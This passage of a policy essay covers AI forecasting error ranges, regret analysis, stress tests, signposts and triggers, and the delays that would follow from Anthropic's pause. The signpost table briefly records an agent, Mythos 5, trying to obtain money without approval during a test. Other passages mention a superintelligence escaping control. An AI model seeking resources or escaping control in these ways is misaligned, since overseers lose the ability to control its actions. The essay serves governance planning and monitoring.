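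The largest errors appear when people apply test results to real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizons in AI 2027 were 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own researchers' tasks, and 114 times as long as Google's. A factor of 111 is 6.8 doublings, so if horizons on real work grew at the same rate as METR's, they would be about two years behind the story at METR's recent pace, or four at its older one. AI 2027 based its horizons on METR's kind of task, so this is not a fair test of that one forecast, but the events in the story depend on agents doing real research.

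Employment has often changed more slowly than AI experts expected. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals are still training them a decade later. Even call centres have lost jobs only slowly. Spending on AI, however, has grown faster than expected. In a survey about 2025, forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Businesses can buy a lot of AI without cutting many jobs, so revenue is a poor substitute for employment data.

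### How wide a range should be

These errors are easier to compare in calendar time than in hours of work. On the OECD's steady curve, agents would have reached tasks of a working week in 29 months, but they took about 15, or half as long. AI 2027 predicted developments too early. They moved at 65–75% of its pace, so they took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as in the story.

A range that covers both cases runs from half the projected time to one and a half times it. If agents are projected to reach some level in two years, a planner should allow for one to three years. For a development projected ten years ahead, the range is five to fifteen years, or 2031 to 2041.

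That is a minimum, because it would only just have covered these errors. There are few of them, and they are far from independent, since most depend on METR's tests and cover the same two years. A projection for 2036 also has to allow for events that no projection for 2026 had to, such as a war that stops the supply of chips or a treaty that limits training.

The range should also be skewed differently for different kinds of work. In programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results, recent advances have mostly come earlier than expected, so the range should extend further on the early side. It should extend further on the late side for office work and employment, where recent changes have mostly come later than expected. A single range for "AI progress" would lead a security agency to expect changes too late and an employment ministry to expect them too soon.

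For the most extreme outcome, AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029, a planner has to use a range of probabilities. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Neither has a good enough forecasting record to justify settling on one number, so a planner could use both, and write down the date, the exact question and the measurement that would change the estimates.

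## Testing policies against a wide range of outcomes

The same policy may be the best choice at both Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50%, so a government doesn't always have to decide between them. To find out, it has to estimate the results of each policy in each future.

### Why the best guess is not enough

Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace the software on its scanners, and its best guess is that criminals will have agents able to break into the old software in 24 months. If that guess is right, the hospital can wait six months before it starts. But if the guess could be off by half in either direction, the agents may arrive anywhere from 12 to 36 months from now. If they arrive after 12, the hospital is exposed for six months even if it starts today, and for a year if it waits. If they arrive after 36, a hospital that starts today has paid for its new software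 earlier than necessary. That costs far less than closing wards after an attack, so the hospital should plan for the early end of the range.

The best guess would be enough if the hospital could act within a week, or if acting too early were as bad as acting too late. Governments are usually slower to act than hospitals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time.

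The range of outcomes also has to include different speeds of change after the first superhuman agents appear. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. Two ministers could therefore agree that such agents will arrive in 2028 and still want opposite policies, because one expects to have ten years to respond and the other only one year.

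### A worked example with invented costs

In this example, agents may improve slowly, steadily or fast. A government can wait, it can monitor agents and prepare rules that take effect when measurements cross set thresholds, or it can impose strict rules now. The costs in this table are invented and could be in billions of pounds.

| Policy | Slow future | Steady future | Fast future | Largest regret |
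|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| Monitor, with triggers | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Strict rules now | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. The lowest costs are 0 in the slow future, 2 in the steady one and 3 in the fast one. Subtracting these from each policy's costs gives regrets of 0, 2 and 17 for waiting; 1, 0 and 3 for monitoring; and 5, 2 and 0 for strict rules. Monitoring is the best policy only in the steady future, but its regret is never more than 3. A government that has no idea how likely each future is might choose it for that reason.

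Now suppose that only the slow and fast futures are possible, and the fast one has probability p. The expected costs are

waiting: 20p

monitoring: (1 − p) × 1 + 6p = 1 + 5p

strict rules: (1 − p) × 5 + 3p = 5 − 2p

Waiting has a lower expected loss than monitoring only if 20p is less than 1 + 5p, so p must be below 1/15, or about 7%. Strict rules have a lower expected loss than monitoring only if 5 − 2p is less than 1 + 5p, so p must be above 4/7, or about 57%. Erdil's 20% and a figure just above 50% both lie between these limits. With these losses, a government that used either estimate as the chance of the fast future could choose monitoring without deciding which estimate is right.

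The limits move when the costs change:

| Change to the costs | Waiting is cheapest below | Strict rules are cheapest above | Policy with the smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 57% | Monitoring |
| Waiting costs 100 in the fast future | 1% | 57% | Monitoring |
| Strict rules cost 10 in the slow future | 7% | 75% | Monitoring |
| Monitoring costs 15 in the fast future | 17% | 25% | Strict rules |

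The last row matters most because the case for monitoring depends on whether the government can act in time. If the rules arrive too late to prevent most of the damage, monitoring costs 15 instead of 6 and is the cheapest policy only in a narrow band.

Choosing by regret alone ignores how likely each future is. Suppose a planner adds an explosive future in which waiting costs 100, monitoring 60 and strict rules 10. Monitoring's largest regret jumps to 50, so strict rules become the choice with the smallest maximum regret, even if the explosive future has a one-in-a-million chance. If the other three futures are equally likely, monitoring has a lower expected cost than strict rules until the probability of the explosive future reaches about 2%. A planner who includes extreme futures therefore needs at least a rough idea of their probability.

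### The Government Office for Science's three exercises

Few departments can put a number in every cell of such a table. The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises that don't require numbers.

In backcasting, a team describes the future it wants and works backwards to today. Suppose it wants anyone refused benefits by an AI agent in 2030 to get a hearing with a person within a week. The department then needs trained hearing officers by 2029, a budget for them in 2028 and a trial in 2027. The team also separates what Britain controls from what it can only influence. Britain can train the officers, but it can only press American AI companies to keep usable records of their agents' decisions.

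Stress testing means checking a proposed policy against all five scenarios to find where it fails, who gains or loses, and what the department should change now. For example, a rule might require an official to approve every refusal an agent recommends. In Slow Burn this rule probably works, because agents need regular human help anyway. In Open Frontier it may catch decisions by agents that criminals have hijacked. But in Transformation Economy people override AI less and less, and in Take-Off they nearly always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. The department could plant some deliberately wrong refusals among the real ones to see whether officials notice. This check would be useful in every scenario, and the department could start it immediately.

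The remaining exercise is to ask how a shock would disrupt the plan. A policy that everyone expects to work might fail, for example because nobody can test a general-purpose system in all its uses. A trend might break, for instance if a newcomer overtook the big technology companies and they couldn't catch up. Or something unexpected but welcome might happen, such as the office's example of the whole world supporting common safety standards. A strike by the officials who approve the refusals would be a good shock to try on the approval rule.

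In its reading guide, the office also asks whether the planners' own proposal makes some scenarios more likely, a question they easily forget. For example, a subsidy for open-weight models would make the Open Frontier scenario more likely.

### How the health department adapted the scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care kept the office's framework but assumed that advanced AI would exist, rather than treating AI capability as uncertain. It asked how the health system would use, govern and benefit from that AI. It redefined access as whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and on whom it would then depend. It also expanded global cooperation to include whether Britain builds its AI or buys it.

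The department chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and made each more extreme by extending it further into the future. It then compared them under the same headings, including patients' experience, the workforce and equity. Clinicians, regulators, academics and AI experts said in interviews whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing. The team coded the anonymised transcripts to refine the scenarios.

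Using the same headings is good practice because it stops a team from discussing jobs in one future and privacy in another. Leaving out both slow scenarios is riskier. A health service's plan to close a training course for radiographers because agents will soon read the scans would look sensible in all three chosen futures. The department would find the mistake only in futures where agents stay unreliable, which it has removed. The published account describes the method but gives no example of a policy that changed as a result.

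### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which uses computers to run a much larger stress test. Analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They simulate how it performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for conditions that the failures share, change the policy and test it again. Decision makers then choose among the improved versions, usually by trading cost against protection.

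A small version of this test can be done by hand. Suppose a government will start writing rules for unsupervised agents when the agents can complete office tasks that take a person a day. Suppose also that serious harm begins when they can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 20 days. Task length has to double 4.3 times to go from one day to 20. If each doubling takes four months, the government has about 17 months to finish the rules, and the policy fails if they take longer.

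The policy can be tested against doubling times of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 months, with rules that take 6, 12, 18 or 24 months to write. It fails in eight of the 24 resulting futures, all with a doubling time of five months or less. Raising the alarm earlier, at half-day tasks, reduces the failures to six, while writing the rules in half the time reduces the failures to two. The government should therefore focus on drafting the rules in advance rather than on raising the alarm earlier.

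The 24 futures aren't equally likely, so eight failures don't imply a one-in-three chance of failure. The method also misses failures that occur only outside the range of futures tested. If horizons for office work doubled every month, even rules that took only six months would come too late, and testing against these 24 futures wouldn't show it.

### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is an observable event or measurement that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a prepared response begins. The table has a signpost for each part of the agent's description and for its coding and hacking skill. The triggers and responses are only examples.

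| Part of the description | Signpost | Reading in 2026 | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans over long periods | Longest real office task agents complete 80% of the time | About 12 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI, on Naam's figures | Eight hours: firms must keep logs of unsupervised agents |
| Learns continuously | Improvement over 100 days in the same job, with no new model | Lasting gains still come mostly from retraining | Clear improvement: inspectors retest agents every month |
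| Acts on the internet | Agents that get money or servers without approval | Mythos 5 tried to find money during a test and failed | First confirmed success: stricter identity checks for renting servers |
| Outperforms people at most computer-based tasks | Share of office occupations in which agents meet employers' standards | None of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | One quarter: more money for retraining and income support |
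| Codes well enough to speed up AI research | Pace of AI progress compared with 2024 | About twice as fast at Anthropic | Three times: compulsory waits before companies use new models for research |
| Hacks better than people | How far open-weight models trail the best | Four to seven months | Under three months: emergency funds for patching public systems |

Triggers have to allow for the time between measurements. If a horizon doubles every 3.6 months and is measured every three months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 between readings. A government that wants to act before agents reach eight-hour tasks should therefore set the trigger at about four and a half hours. It should also decide in advance what would end the response, or a temporary rule may last for decades.

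A company should not be the only one to measure a signpost that could lead to restrictions on its business. A regulator that relied on METR's study of Anthropic would also need the right to see the evidence missing from the public version.

The planned response to a trigger must also be possible to carry out. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warn that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately across the whole industry, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. If they are right, nobody could currently enforce the response to the table's AI research trigger on every company.

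### Scenario scrutiny

A stress test examines how a policy fares in a given future. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) instead starts with the policy and requires its supporters to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, they have to ask what happens next and whether everybody is following their incentives. If they can't write such a story, something is probably wrong with the proposal.

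The simplest failure is a proposal with no content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may find, when they try to write a scenario about it, that they don't know which countries would decide what. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers displaced by earlier machines because the machines couldn't do the new jobs, but a general AI might learn those too. Still others stop too early. If America's plan is to beat China to AGI, the scenario's writer has to work out what America does with its lead before China catches up.

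The project found a mistake in its own plan this way. The plan called for America and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. So the project added an earlier crash programme to the story to develop that technology, which changed its view of what governments should do now.

A proposal can also miss the main problem. A law that makes AI companies pay for damage, for example, would hardly affect OpenBrain's decision in AI 2027 about whether to keep using Agent-4. The project accepts that such a law may be valuable in a scenario where the danger comes from criminals and the courts still work.

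The method's main weakness is that a good writer can make almost any policy succeed in a story by having everyone else cooperate. The project says passing the test isn't enough, and compares it to requiring a blueprint from a building firm before considering its bid. For modest policies, it suggests asking how likely the story is and how much the writer had to contrive the plot to make the policy work. An opponent could also write a story in which the policy fails, and the two writers could then argue about which steps are more plausible.

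A detailed story can also make its author overconfident, and it doesn't show which details matter. The project therefore recommends writing several stories with different starting points. One reader objected that leaders often act on pride or impulse, so a story in which every country follows its interests may be a poor guide. War games partly address this problem because human players sometimes take offence.

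### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa working through scenarios for 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, the organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers into 30 possible scenarios. They picked five, three of which involve superintelligence. They deliberately favoured extreme cases because they thought governments were least prepared for them.

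The report sorts policies into two groups. "No regrets" actions help in most or all scenarios, such as defending computer systems, protecting whistleblowers and keeping copies of vital knowledge in case somebody has to shut down the internet. "Necessary bets" matter mainly in one scenario, such as emergency off-switches for a superintelligence that has escaped control. The usual approach is to carry out the no-regrets actions and only prepare the necessary bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that progress could be too sudden for this, so governments may have to carry out both as soon as possible. They consider the cost modest compared with the stakes.

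Some of the report's bets conflict, so governments can't fully pursue all of them at once. The report recommends removing regulations that hold back AI adoption if AI stalls, and setting international limits on how much of society AI runs if it comes close to human level. A government can still draft the limits while it promotes adoption. Some of the bets, such as stockpiles and citizen defence brigades, are also not cheap.

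The report also argues that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to prepare. That argument is persuasive only with an estimate of the damage. In the worked example, a 5% chance of the fast future is slightly too low to justify monitoring, which has an expected loss of 1.25, compared with 1 for waiting. Monitoring becomes the better choice if the loss from waiting in the fast future is more than 25 instead of 20. Cass-Beggs and da Mota have far larger losses in mind, up to human extinction.

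Participants also wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, with specific measurements and responses tied to them. Some warned that the belief that a rival had superintelligence could start a conflict, even if it was false. A false alarm from the monitoring system could therefore be dangerous, which is a good reason to require two independent measurements before any military response.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay would buy

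On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that delaying an Anthropic training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but can use better methods.

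Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because each generation's delay also holds up the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock tested this idea with the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Lifland's figures in the table are for waits that apply throughout the take-off.

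| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
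| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Even the longer wait gains only months, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time.

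The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence because they come from the same model. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising result has real value. This change delays the arrival of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is four times the longest delay in the table.

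The decision could still be worthwhile despite the figure of two to three days. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making models reliably act as intended). If staff use the six weeks to stop a thief from copying the model, the benefit could be large even though the timeline hardly changes. The cost also looks tolerable so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost. A fair way to test the policy would be to list the security and alignment work that Anthropic finished in those weeks and would otherwise have skipped.

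Critics want Anthropic to slow down far more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would require a deal with China because America's lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. He doesn't specify what test result would lead the company to that conclusion, and without one outsiders can't hold it to the commitment.

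### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

The evidence on scenario planning is thin, and most of it concerns what people believe rather than how well they decide. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. That is usually an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow. But Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that experts who imagined many different routes to each outcome raised their probabilities until the total was well over 100%. Scenarios can therefore make people consider unlikely futures they would have ignored, but also lead them to overestimate how likely those futures are.

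In a 2018 article, René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum compared firms' foresight work in 2008 with their performance in 2015 and found that the better-prepared firms were more profitable. But this may be because well-run firms are better at both foresight and making a profit.

The evidence from governments mostly shows that they use scenarios. The British office reports that departments across government have used its earlier set and regularly ask for it, which is evidence of demand but not of better policy. Canada's example is discouraging. Fifteen months after the Ottawa workshop, the government published an AI strategy that, according to the research network RAS-NSA (2026), emphasizes economic benefits but doesn't address security or military matters. The workshop may still have influenced work that isn't public. It did enter the debate. An essay from RAS-NSA cites it in arguing that Canada should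 prepare, and adds that more than thirty members of parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority.

Governments could get better evidence cheaply by giving a scenario workshop to 20 of 40 policy teams, chosen at random. Reviewers who don't know which teams took part would then score all the plans. The Centre for Future Generations recommends combining scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. This would also help, because reviewers could compare the projections with events a few years later.

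### Inaction, haste and the race

Workshop participants argued that many protective measures help in all five scenarios, so nobody has to know which future is coming before starting on them. This answers a minister who resists acting because each scenario calls for a different policy. Waiting is also a policy, and in the regret table's example it has by far the largest regret. Officials can also set a date by which they will choose, based on what the signposts show by then.

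Alarming scenarios can cause the opposite problem. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), published eight days after METR's study of Anthropic, called for an aggressive slowdown or a pause within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic argues that without intervention superintelligence may arrive in early 2028, so work that takes longer to produce results will often come too late. His conclusion follows if the date is right, but the date depends heavily on one study and on models in which a single assumption can shift the result by 20 months. Waiting for certainty would be no better, since it might then be too late to act. A sensible compromise is to make early measures easy to reverse, for example a compulsory waiting period that expires after a year unless new measurements justify extending it, and to demand stronger evidence for anything permanent. Jurkovic partly does this, because he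 would lobby the federal government for a pause only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

A harder objection to answer is that publishing a race scenario may encourage the race. Officials who read that the leader gains everything may decide to speed up, and their rivals can read the same story. A vivid scenario could make this worse by persuading one government that the other is close to winning, which is the kind of false belief that concerned the Ottawa participants.

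The AI Futures Project can reply that AI companies and governments were competing long before AI 2027, and that nearly everyone dies in the scenario's race ending, including the winners. Asking what a country would do with its lead also shows that people often want to win without having thought much about it. Axios sums up the message of AI 2040, the group's later scenario, as "slow everything down". None of this shows how readers react, though, and they may remember the race better than the warning. Researchers could test this before publication by giving some officials only the race ending and others both endings, then asking both groups whether they would support an agreement with China.
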